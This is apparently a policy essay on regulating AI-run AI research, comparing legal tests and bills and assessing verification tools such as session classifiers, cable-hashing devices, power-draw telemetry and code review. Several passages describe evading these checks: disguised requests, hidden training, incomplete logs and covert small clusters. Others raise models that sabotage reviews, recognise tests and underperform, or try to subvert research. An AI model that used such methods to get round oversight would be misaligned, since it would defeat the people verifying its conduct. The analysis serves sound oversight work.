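Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count any use of AI in this work as automation. This definition is sensible for tracking a trend, but a ban that used it would stop almost all AI development. They cite figures that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of Google's new code.

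A narrower rule could forbid AI to run experiments unless a person approves each one. Inspectors would compare a company's record of experiments with its record of approvals. Companies could comply with very little effort. In Weco AI's eight-day experiment, the upper agent proposed 99 rewrites, so a person approving each one would have clicked a button about 12 times a day. A search in the Auto-Research Arena starts a new run every ten minutes, and an employee could keep up with that too.

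The rule would be stricter if the law required real review. Suppose a reviewer must spend 30 minutes on each experiment. A hundred ten-minute experiments take about 17 hours without review, but one reviewer working eight-hour days would need more than six days to review them. The company could hire more reviewers, but every experiment would then have a labour cost, which would weaken the agents' main advantage, cheap trial and error. Regulators would still struggle to tell whether a reviewer had examined an experiment carefully or just let the 30 minutes pass.

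An approval rule also doesn't account for where the ideas come from. Chan and colleagues describe an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If a company had a model choose every idea while people started the runs, the research would count as human under the rule, but the settings search would be forbidden because it runs all night unattended.

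### What the research is about

Another kind of rule would list topics that AI may not work on, such as training methods, training data, model architecture (how a model's parts fit together) and chip code. Inspectors would look at what the agents had changed. Such a rule is easier to check than one based on autonomy, because companies normally keep a record of every change to their code.

Article VIII of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts research into AI algorithms and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. It distinguishes prohibited research from controlled research, which may be allowed under supervision. They hope the restriction will do almost no damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

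A list of forbidden topics can easily cover too much. If the list includes training methods, it covers routine jobs such as fixing a training script or searching for better training settings. Officials could put these jobs in the controlled category, but they would then have to supervise an enormous number of them.

The list also misses topics nobody thought to include. For example, an agent that rewrites its own software may become a better researcher without changing any training method, data, architecture or chip code. Adding agent software to the list would close that gap, but it would also regulate every company that builds a customer service bot. Scher and colleagues expect their restrictions to grow, and they might extend them to alternatives to deep learning, the current method of training large networks of weights, because a successful alternative would probably need far less compute.

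### What the research is for

Under the MIRI wording, whether research is restricted depends largely on where it leads. The restrictions apply to research "that advances towards ASI or would undermine the agreement", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars are explicitly exempt.

To apply a test of purpose, a regulator would read project plans, budgets and the instructions that staff gave their agents. The test gives sensible results in easy cases. For example, the regulator would allow an agent to tune a model that spots tumours, but would stop an agent told to make the next general-purpose model cheaper to train.

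An exemption for narrow applications could also cover methods that can spread to other fields. The transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, came from work on machine translation. Its inventors tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, so such an exemption could well have covered their research.

A stated purpose is also easy to fake. The Biological Weapons Convention has this weakness, since it permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. AI companies often wouldn't need to lie, because one project, such as Anthropic's work on weak supervision, can serve both safety and capability. If governments exempted safety research based on its stated purpose, anyone who could write a plausible project description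 could get the exemption.

### How large the gain turns out to be

A test of results avoids arguments about motive. One of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose is how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of performance. A law could apply the same idea to a single method and forbid it if

**C_old ÷ C_new > 1.1**

where C_old is the training compute that the existing method needs to reach a fixed score, and C_new is what the new method needs. This would forbid any efficiency gain above 10%.

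Researchers could get round this limit in small steps. Twenty-three successive 5% improvements in efficiency would each be legal, but together they would give a gain of just over threefold (1.05^23 ≈ 3.07). To prevent this, inspectors could compare every method with a fixed reference, such as the best method known when the agreement began.

The answer would still depend on the size of the test. Chen and colleagues tested six of the winning programs for longer. In half-hour runs, these programs were about 1.4 to 1.75 times as efficient as the starting program, but after an hour all six had fallen behind it. An inspector would have forbidden them based on the shorter test but allowed them based on the longer one. The Chinchilla scaling laws pose the opposite problem, because their benefit hardly shows in small runs and a compute cap would forbid large ones.

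This test also covers work that nobody worries about. TPE, the statistical method in the Arena, cut training time by 15%, although part of that reduction came from a slightly lower quality requirement. A 10% limit could therefore forbid a search for better settings. But measuring training FLOP misses gains from faster chip code or better agent software.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows how much an idea will help until someone has tried it. A researcher could break the law by running an innocent-looking experiment that went unusually well, and by then the knowledge would exist. Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden jumps, because steady progress gives some warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Measured efficiency is therefore a poor way to decide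 who has committed an offence, though it is a good guide to how far regulators should lower a cap.

### How much computing power it uses

A law could forbid any AI-run project that uses more than, say, 10^21 FLOP, including the inference that runs the AI researchers. Regulators would only need to know how many chips a project used and for how many hours.

Such a limit would miss a lot of research. One search in the Arena took about 10^19 FLOP of training, so a single permitted project could include dozens of them. Half of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list needed less than 10^21 FLOP. A company could also split a large project into several small ones to stay under the limit.

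The same limit might stop Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, which used about $18,000 of compute. If all of that money had been spent renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would have bought 9,000 chip-hours, or roughly 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization. So a compute limit could block a safety project while allowing a search for better training methods.

Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced a bill of this type in California, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that companies may devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Companies would publish monthly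 reports on how they divide compute between safety work and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not specify which ones.

A second article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the office's powers as conditional. The office could restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or delay the internal use of new models, after a finding that AI was advancing dangerously fast. The two accounts don't make clear whether any limit would apply from the start. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Josh Becker, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is one sentence long and doesn't resolve this.

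A limit on the share of compute would still allow a large company to do a lot of AI-run research. If the limit were 10%, a company with 100,000 H100s could use 10,000 of them, enough for more than 12,000 experiments a year of 10^22 FLOP each. It could double its research by doubling its chips. More efficient models would loosen the limit further. If the compute needed for inference fell to a third each year, the office would have to cut the allowance by about 24% every quarter to keep the number of AI researchers the company could run constant.

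Somebody also has to decide which compute counts towards the limit. A company's agents might use the same model and chips to handle customer requests in the morning and work on a training method in the afternoon. If safety work didn't count, companies would have an incentive to label other work as safety work. The California bill therefore needs a further test, probably of a job's subject or purpose, to determine which jobs count.

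The waiting period is far easier to define, because a regulator can check it against a calendar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions a similar idea from Lifland and colleagues, a required delay before a company may use a model for AI research. Such a delay could slow a company that trains a stronger model every few months. It would matter less under a compute cap, because new models would improve more slowly and existing ones would soon be past their waiting period.

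### The six jobs under each test

The table applies one simple version of each test:

- The autonomy test forbids AI to run experiments or change research software without a person's approval.
- The subject test forbids AI to work on training methods, training data, architecture or chip code.
- The purpose test forbids AI work meant to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.
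- The efficiency test forbids AI work that reduces the FLOP needed for training enough to count as a gain above 10%.
- The compute test forbids AI-run projects above 10^21 FLOP.

For simplicity, the settings search counts as AI.

| Job | Autonomy | Subject | Purpose | Efficiency gain | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight settings search | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the model | Depends on the result | Allowed |
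| Fixing a training script | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speeding up chip code | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing data for another model | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the model | Depends on the result | Allowed |
| Agent rewriting its own software | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the length |
| Safety research that improves training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

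Using a model to write the training data stays within the compute limit because running it takes about two operations per weight for each token. A model that uses 30 billion weights takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to write ten billion tokens.

The subject test forbids the most, five of the six jobs, but the one it allows is among those a cap's designers should worry about. The compute test instead forbids too little, allowing most of the work that matters. The purpose test comes closest to what a cap needs, but it relies heavily on companies' own accounts of their work.

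Combining the two tests is of limited help. A rule that forbade only unapproved work on the listed subjects would allow the bug fix, the training data and the agent that rewrites itself. A rule that forbade anything failing either test would forbid all six jobs.

### Bills that define the AI instead of the research

Most of the federal proposals would ban building a particular kind of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the best known of them on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules.

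Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's leading models arguably meet the first definition already, since they match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much else, but it is unclear how many domains count as a broad range.

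The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Only self-modification has much to do with AI-run research, and it is a poor way to identify it. Almost any coding agent has this capacity, because it can edit the files that control its own behaviour. But an agent can improve the training of another model, as agents did in the Arena, without modifying itself.

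Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Loose wording is particularly risky because violators could face up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes the bill because it "clearly goes too far".

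Reason reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would much more directly address the AI-run research that a compute cap still allows, but its effect would depend on how a bill defined self-improvement.

Representative Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act shows how difficult it is to define which AI-run research is forbidden. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would forbid recursive self-improvement by AI models, as well as models that alter their own basic goals or the safeguards that keep them contained and let people switch them off. Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC, but Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not seen the bill.

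A model that helps train its successor doesn't literally improve itself, because the successor has different weights. On a narrow reading, Khanna's ban would apply only when a model changes its own weights or software. On a wide reading, it would cover any company whose model writes code for the next one, including Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the code.

The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity, so the definition would eventually determine mainly who needed permission. A wide definition does less harm in a licensing system than in a permanent ban. The criminal penalties also apply to acts that are easier to identify, such as disabling a kill switch or a logging system.

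The sponsors of California's December package of AI bills described one of its aims as a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence", according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's bill contains the moratorium and, as Focal News describes it, would temporarily stop companies from developing the technology for recursive self-improvement. McNerney has also proposed that outside evaluators keep AI development under constant human supervision.

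A ban on developing a technology is broader than a ban on models that use it, and might cover agent software that nobody has yet used to improve a model. The public descriptions also leave the meaning of self-improvement unclear. Focal News described it on December 7 as AI systems building more capable successors, and on December 8 as AI improving itself without human intervention. Anthropic's current way of working arguably fits the first description, but it doesn't fit the second because its researchers still choose the goals.

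### Which measurements could support a legal limit?

Chan and colleagues offer the fullest list of metrics a regulator could use, with 14 in all. They designed the metrics to track automation and its effects, and consider none of them reliable alone. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the metrics give no clear level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic publishes several such measures but has not proposed values that would trigger limits on its research.

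Six of the metrics bear most directly on a definition:

| Metric | How a company would produce it | Weakness as a legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Compare the compute needed for a fixed score from year to year | Known only after the research, and varies with scale |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey staff each time they make such a decision | Staff report on themselves, and someone must define "high-stakes" |
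| Researchers' time | Install time-tracking software | Raises privacy concerns, and hours of review don't prove careful review |
| Compute by activity | Sort computing jobs into categories | Depends on the definitions of the categories |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Calculate it from the accounts | Rises whenever a company buys more chips |
| Permission lists | Write down what AI may do with and without human approval | Actual practice may differ from the list |

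For confidential reports to governments, Chan and colleagues favour high-stakes decisions, the two compute measures and a count of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. These are reasonable to report but make poor legal limits, because a company can exceed the limit without automating anything. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on the rest of its research budget, so compute is 75% of the total. If it doubles its spending on compute, the share rises to 86%, even if people still do all the research.

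Permission lists look more promising. A law could name actions that always require a person's approval, such as starting a training run above a certain size or giving a new model access to research systems. Employees would know what they may not delegate to AI, and a violation would be a specific event with a date. Approval could still become a formality, but these decisions would be few enough for a person to examine each one properly.

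A bipartisan House bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to track how well leading models can do AI research autonomously, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports. This would measure what a model can do, whereas most of the metrics in the table concern what companies do with it. The difference is important under a compute cap because a company could run ten times as many copies of an existing model on research without any change in the model's test score.

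Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into "overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI development". Several of the bills are already too broad, judging by their summaries.

### Listing what is allowed

Scher and colleagues also propose that developers be allowed to use only approved methods, for example from a published list, in training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This rule doesn't require anyone to define forbidden research. Inspectors would treat a new method in such a run as evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

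A list of this kind would apply whether a person or an AI found the method. If an agent discovered a better way to update a model's weights, no company could lawfully use it in a larger run until officials approved it. Officials could lower the compute cap whenever they approved a more efficient method, which would keep effective compute roughly level. Engineers would also know before starting a run whether it was legal.

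The approved list also has gaps. It would not apply below 10^22 FLOP, where agents can run thousands of small experiments, or to agent software, which needs no training. It also would not stop a covert project from using a method that someone else had discovered and published. Governments worried about those gaps would still need a limit on the research itself.

A licence is probably the most workable form for that limit. Companies would need a permit before their agents could use more than a small monthly allowance of compute on listed subjects, and a person would have to approve certain named decisions. The bug fix would remain legal without a special exception because it uses almost no compute. If the allowance covered a company's total and not each project, companies couldn't avoid the limit by splitting up the work. But an allowance of 10^21 FLOP a month would still permit dozens of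 searches like those in the Arena, so even this version would only slow the efficiency research that needs the least compute.

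## Could inspectors see AI-run research on the chips they monitor?

A licence of this kind works only if inspectors can find out what a company's AI agents are doing. If the company cooperates, they probably can. Software that reads the agents' instructions and code should notice most research projects, and AI companies already run similar software to catch people who ask for help with weapons. But a company that wanted to cheat could leave sessions out of its logs, and no method available today could prove to a rival government that a company's logs are complete.

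Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check compliance with a restriction on AI research. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five are for chips that inspectors have already located. Scher expects automated checks to work best for declared organisations, because such checks can protect a company's secrets and pass only suspicious cases to a person.

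### Reading what the models write

An inference classifier is a program, often a small language model, that reads a session and estimates whether it breaks a rule. Under Scher's proposal, classifiers would read every prompt, every command an agent gives to other software and everything the model writes. They would alert inspectors when a session looked like forbidden research. A person would still have to decide whether anyone had broken the rule.

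The best-documented example is Anthropic's system for stopping people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. In one version, about 10% of exchanges went to the second classifier, which used roughly three times as much compute as the first. Running the second classifier on every exchange would have taken more than twice as much compute as the two-stage system.

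The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single technique that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

AI research is harder to recognise than a question about nerve gas, because an agent that adjusts a learning rate might be improving a tumour detector or a general-purpose model, and it may not be possible to tell which from the session. Anthropic already weakens Claude's help with developing leading language models, so it has some way of recognising such requests. But it has much less reason than an inspector to worry about the ones it misses.

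Users can also disguise their requests, but this often makes the model worse at the task, which helps the inspector. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A loss like that would badly hurt a research project that depends on days of careful reasoning. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less.

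### How many false alarms would there be?

Forbidden research would probably make up a tiny share of all AI use, so even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's AI companies handle 100 million sessions a day and 1,000 of them are forbidden research. A classifier that detects 95% of the forbidden sessions would flag 950 and miss 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

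If each flag took a person ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. A second classifier could greatly reduce this work. The table shows two possibilities for how many false alarms it would let through, assuming that it keeps 95% of the correct flags.

| Method | Forbidden sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
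|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 2,100 |
| Second stage keeps 10% of false alarms | about 900 | 10,000 | 8% | 230 |
| Second stage keeps 1% of false alarms | about 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 40 |

The second stage misses about 50 more forbidden sessions. It removes more false alarms when the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both flag the same ordinary training code, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

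A false alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic for weapons questions. At Anthropic's rates, 100 million sessions a day would produce 50,000 flags with the new system and 380,000 with the old one. The false alarm rate could well be higher for AI research, and at 1% the first classifier would wrongly flag a million sessions a day.

Inspectors could do better by judging customers instead of single sessions. A customer with 100 innocent sessions would have about a one in ten chance of getting a false flag, while a forbidden project of 100 sessions would get about 95 flags, so inspectors could ignore customers with only one or two. But false alarms aren't random. An engineer who trains tumour detectors all day would set off the same alarm repeatedly, at least until someone checked and cleared the project. Inspectors would also have to know which accounts belong to the same customer.

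### Proving that the filter saw everything

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which records what happened, from verification, which gives a regulator good reason to believe the record. A company that filters its own traffic is only monitoring, because it could switch the filter off for some customers, use a weaker filter than it claims or show inspectors a false log. Scher expects that companies could easily add AI research to their lists of prohibited uses but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that their filters cover everything.

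Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Major providers already use the basic technology for fifteen of them, such as counting the tokens in each request. But Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable government that runs the models itself, which is the most important case for a treaty.

An inspector first needs to know that the company ran the filter it says it uses. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes one way to show this, using a protected area of a chip called a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps the data inside private and signs a statement identifying the program that is running, so an outsider can check the statement without reading anyone's prompts. But the inspector has to trust the chip's maker, which would be hard for China when the chip is American. The signed statement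 also covers only the sessions the company sends through the protected area.

Inspectors can check separately which model wrote a given text. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and the random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that inspectors rerun the declared model with the recorded seed and settings and count the tokens that differ from the original text. They can check all the tokens at once instead of regenerating them one by one, because a single pass over the finished text gives the model's probabilities at every position.

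Even an honest company would produce some mismatches, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. *DiFR* (2025) covers how to verify inference despite these differences. The differences may also become less of a problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that inference can already be exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same.

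A match shows that the declared model wrote the text in the log, but the log could still be incomplete. Cankaya and colleagues propose to deal with this by putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data says. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later pick some at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data at a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random challenges find at least one false record with probability

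**1 − (1 − p)^k**

With 3,200 challenges, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand. If each session is one record and the company misreports only the forbidden sessions, which make up one in 100,000, the same number of challenges has a 3% chance of catching it. Inspectors would need about 320,000 challenges for a 96% chance, which is possible only if machines do the checking.

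Nobody has built this system yet. Its designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also assume that inspectors can rule out any other way for data to leave the building. Agents could do their research entirely inside the data centre, and a better training method may be only a few lines of code, so the designers would add separate checks on how the chips inside are used.

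*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one such check, compute accounting, in which operators collect a receipt for each job and show that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity. This could give good evidence that nobody did a huge training run, but much weaker evidence that nobody did research. Ten thousand H100s supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. If receipts account for 99% of that, the remaining 2,400 chip-hours amount to about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilization. A company would need about 290 days of such gaps for one training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap, but each day's gap would cover the experiments for about 350 searches like those in the Auto-Research Arena, excluding the agents' inference.

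*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could eventually trust a combination of chip security, network devices, physical sensors and human sources. This combination is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Until researchers make substantial progress on the technical parts, according to the paper, a determined government could probably get around them.

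### Telling training from inference

Inspectors can learn something about what a chip is doing without reading the content it processes. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine different readings every second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They used these readings to build a classifier to detect whether a chip was training a model.

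The method for detecting training was right 98.2% of the time, and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. It works because a model in training processes the text, as it does in inference, and then calculates how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. An operator can spread out or hide this extra computation but can't avoid it.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried twenty kinds of disguise. The classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average when tested on a kind it had not seen before, or 92.2% when the disguises were designed by someone who knew how it worked. It detected between 43% and 87% of the training under the hardest of these disguises, but at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips.

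All of these results assume that the operator can't forge the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips offer little trustworthy data of this sort, and instead looks for signs of activity in the timing and memory use of computations. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) don't use the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe, which an inspector could own, around the power cables of one H200, and used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy.

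They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier that was not trained on the disguise it was tested against detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an extra rule. But the experiment used only one chip. Inspectors would also need access to the hardware and would probably have to be on site permanently.

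These methods can't show what a computation is for, which is their main limitation in detecting AI-run research. They would label the computation as inference whether an agent is designing a new training method or a chatbot is writing a poem. A compute cap also permits the agent's small experiments.

Telemetry would be more useful if governments restricted some facilities to inference. Any training there would be a violation, whatever its purpose, and agents could suggest experiments but would have to send them elsewhere to run. Inspectors could concentrate on the remaining sites, where training is allowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related idea, slowing the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that the groups can't train a large model together. That would barely affect small experiments, since 128 H100s can perform 10^21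 FLOP in under six hours.

### Reviewing code, training runs and plans

AI could also review a declared company's code, experiment logs and research documents. In Scher's version, inspectors would receive only short findings, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm, and not the program itself. Such review suits research agents well, because almost everything they try is code. A reviewing model could have read all 99 rewrites in Weco AI's experiment, for instance.

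The findings would be only as reliable as the company's records, and inspectors would have to check that the review covered every change. They would also have to trust the reviewing model, which might overlook a subtle improvement, be tricked, or deliberately sabotage the review.

Scher particularly values reviews of permitted training runs. The company hands over all the code for a run on monitored chips, and a largely automated review checks it for relevant methods that were unknown when the agreement began. As with a list of approved methods, an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. These reviews could stop a covert project from getting the full benefit of a new method by using it on a large monitored cluster, though the project could still use the method on its own chips.

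Training data needs review too, since better data accounted for most of the gain in Patel and Han's small experiments. Inspectors might limit how much of the data AI writes, or which models may write it. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer trained a model on, but Scher considers these methods unready.

Companies could also register their research plans before starting. Inspectors would read each plan, probably with AI help, and approve it or ask for changes. A registered plan proves only what the company said it would do, so registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that it misunderstood the rules. Because an agent decides what to try next only after seeing its last result, a useful plan for an agent would have to set limits, such as a compute budget and a list of the files the agent may change.

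Scher's other checks on declared organisations rely more on people and paperwork:

| Check | What inspectors receive | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Daily access to the company | Whether practice matches the company's reports | A few people can't follow thousands of agents |
| Monitoring software on staff devices | Records of what researchers do at work | Whether staff are directing forbidden projects | Intrusive, and staff may use other devices |
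| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs | Whether different records agree | The company keeps the records |
| Signed statements | Declarations from several employees in different divisions | Who is responsible if a statement is false | Little use against a highly capable violator |
| Tests of new models | Access to each model | Whether ability has risen unexpectedly | A higher score doesn't reveal the cause |
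| Review before publication | Finished research | Whether a result is safe to publish | The research has already happened |

Auditors are the easiest of these to imagine, because regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would see much less by walking around than a nuclear inspector does, and would depend heavily on the automated reviews.

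### Limiting what the models can do

Inspectors would have less to watch if the models on monitored chips couldn't do AI research. One approach is to let the chips run only models from an approved list. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how a developer could have a model tested inside a trusted execution environment and publish the results in a public registry. Users could then verify that they were using the model that had passed. Scher warns that chips can't yet reliably prove which model they are running, and that similar controls on copying films and software have a poor record.

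It's also hard to decide which models to approve. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra can both do efficiency research, so a strict list would exclude them. The same skills are useful for ordinary software, so companies would lose some of the best programming tools available. A more lenient list would allow such models if classifiers monitored them, but it would again be hard to prove that the classifiers checked everything.

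Developers could instead train models to refuse forbidden research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests training them to refuse to violate international agreements in general, and says this should be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work. For far more capable models, it could be as hard as solving alignment. Ansari notes that further training can remove a model's restrictions. Inspectors might notice that training if it ran on monitored chips.

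Another approach is to remove the knowledge a model needs for AI research, either by filtering its training data or by "unlearning", further training meant to make the model forget. Scher says these methods have serious problems with robustness too. An agent that can look up papers could also regain some of the missing knowledge.

Scher mentions two possible limits on new models. Code could make up no more than 5% of the training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The 5% limit would still allow a lot of code. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 30 billion weights could train on about 5.6 trillion tokens before reaching the 10^24 FLOP cap, and about 280 billion of those could be code. Neither limit would affect the capable models that already exist.

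A deeper problem with the ceiling on scores is that a test can show that a model has an ability, but nobody knows how to show that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software. In the study by Chi and colleagues, agents' average score doubled when they reasoned more, and Weco AI got better research from the same models by changing only the code around them. A model that scored below the ceiling in January might be a competent researcher by June without any new training. Some recent models also recognise when someone is testing them, and might do worse in the test than in real work.

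Repeated attempts make it even harder to rule out an ability. A model that fails a research task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Efficiency research often involves making many attempts and keeping whatever works, and an agent with a 3% success rate would succeed about 30 times in 1,000 attempts.

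### Is it easier to justify watching AI than watching people?

Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring human researchers, and cites *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which examines how American courts might treat limits on AI models and research. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to give an AI system free speech rights of its own, so a government wouldn't have to worry about the agent's rights.

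Human researchers have much stronger protection. If the government classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, courts would presume the ban unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a court did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court settled the question.

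The difference between AI and human research is less clear when a person uses an AI system. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms that people write and discuss, and text that people produce with a language model, but probably not a model's weights. In much AI-run research, a person sets the goal and wants to publish the result, so a rule against using agents for that research might also restrict the person's speech.

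Their paper also offers only indirect support for Scher's claim about monitoring, because it covers free speech, the powers of government agencies and fair procedure, not the law on searches and surveillance.

The paper identifies a practical problem for any American agency that has to keep a list of approved models or forbidden methods up to date. Congress would have to give the agency clear authority. Then each major change to the rules could take up to 90 days of White House review, between 30 and 180 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. If both reviews took their full 90 days, the process would last between seven months and a year. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would increase about two- to threefold in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from much of this process.

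Privacy is the strongest objection to the claim that watching AI is easier to justify. Monitoring an agent that works alone on a company's internal project exposes mostly the company's secrets. But people also give public chatbots medical questions, legal problems and unpublished writing, all of which a classifier reads if it reads every session. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. In the invented example, reviewers would look at about 100,000 innocent sessions a day with one classifier and at least 1,000 with two.

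Complete logs would also end some protections customers now have. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, but offers some customers the option of having no data retained. Inspectors who wanted to challenge random sessions months later would need companies to store everything.

Better design could reduce the harm. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that gives the user and the provider the same investigation report and the reason for disclosing it. This would help innocent users challenge a mistake, but it would also warn guilty users that an investigation had begun.

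Governments could also watch companies' internal research agents closely and ordinary customers lightly, for example by reading only sessions that use a lot of computing power. That would spare most people who only chat with an AI, but not programmers, because research agents can be cheap to run. In the study by Chi and colleagues, an attempt to improve a training algorithm used less than $20 worth of AI on average, and an ordinary programming project can easily use as much.

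## Could forbidden research on hidden chips be prevented or found?

Classifiers, cable devices and power probes work only on chips that inspectors know about, so a covert project would use other chips. It would also need a model that can do research and, for now, a few skilled people to direct it. Governments could probably find a hidden data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but would probably miss a cluster of 16. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of that size unregistered, and 16 chips are enough for hundreds of small projects a year. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects, but both depend largely on people who know about the project, and AI agents reduce the number of people it needs.

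### How small can a site be before nobody notices it?

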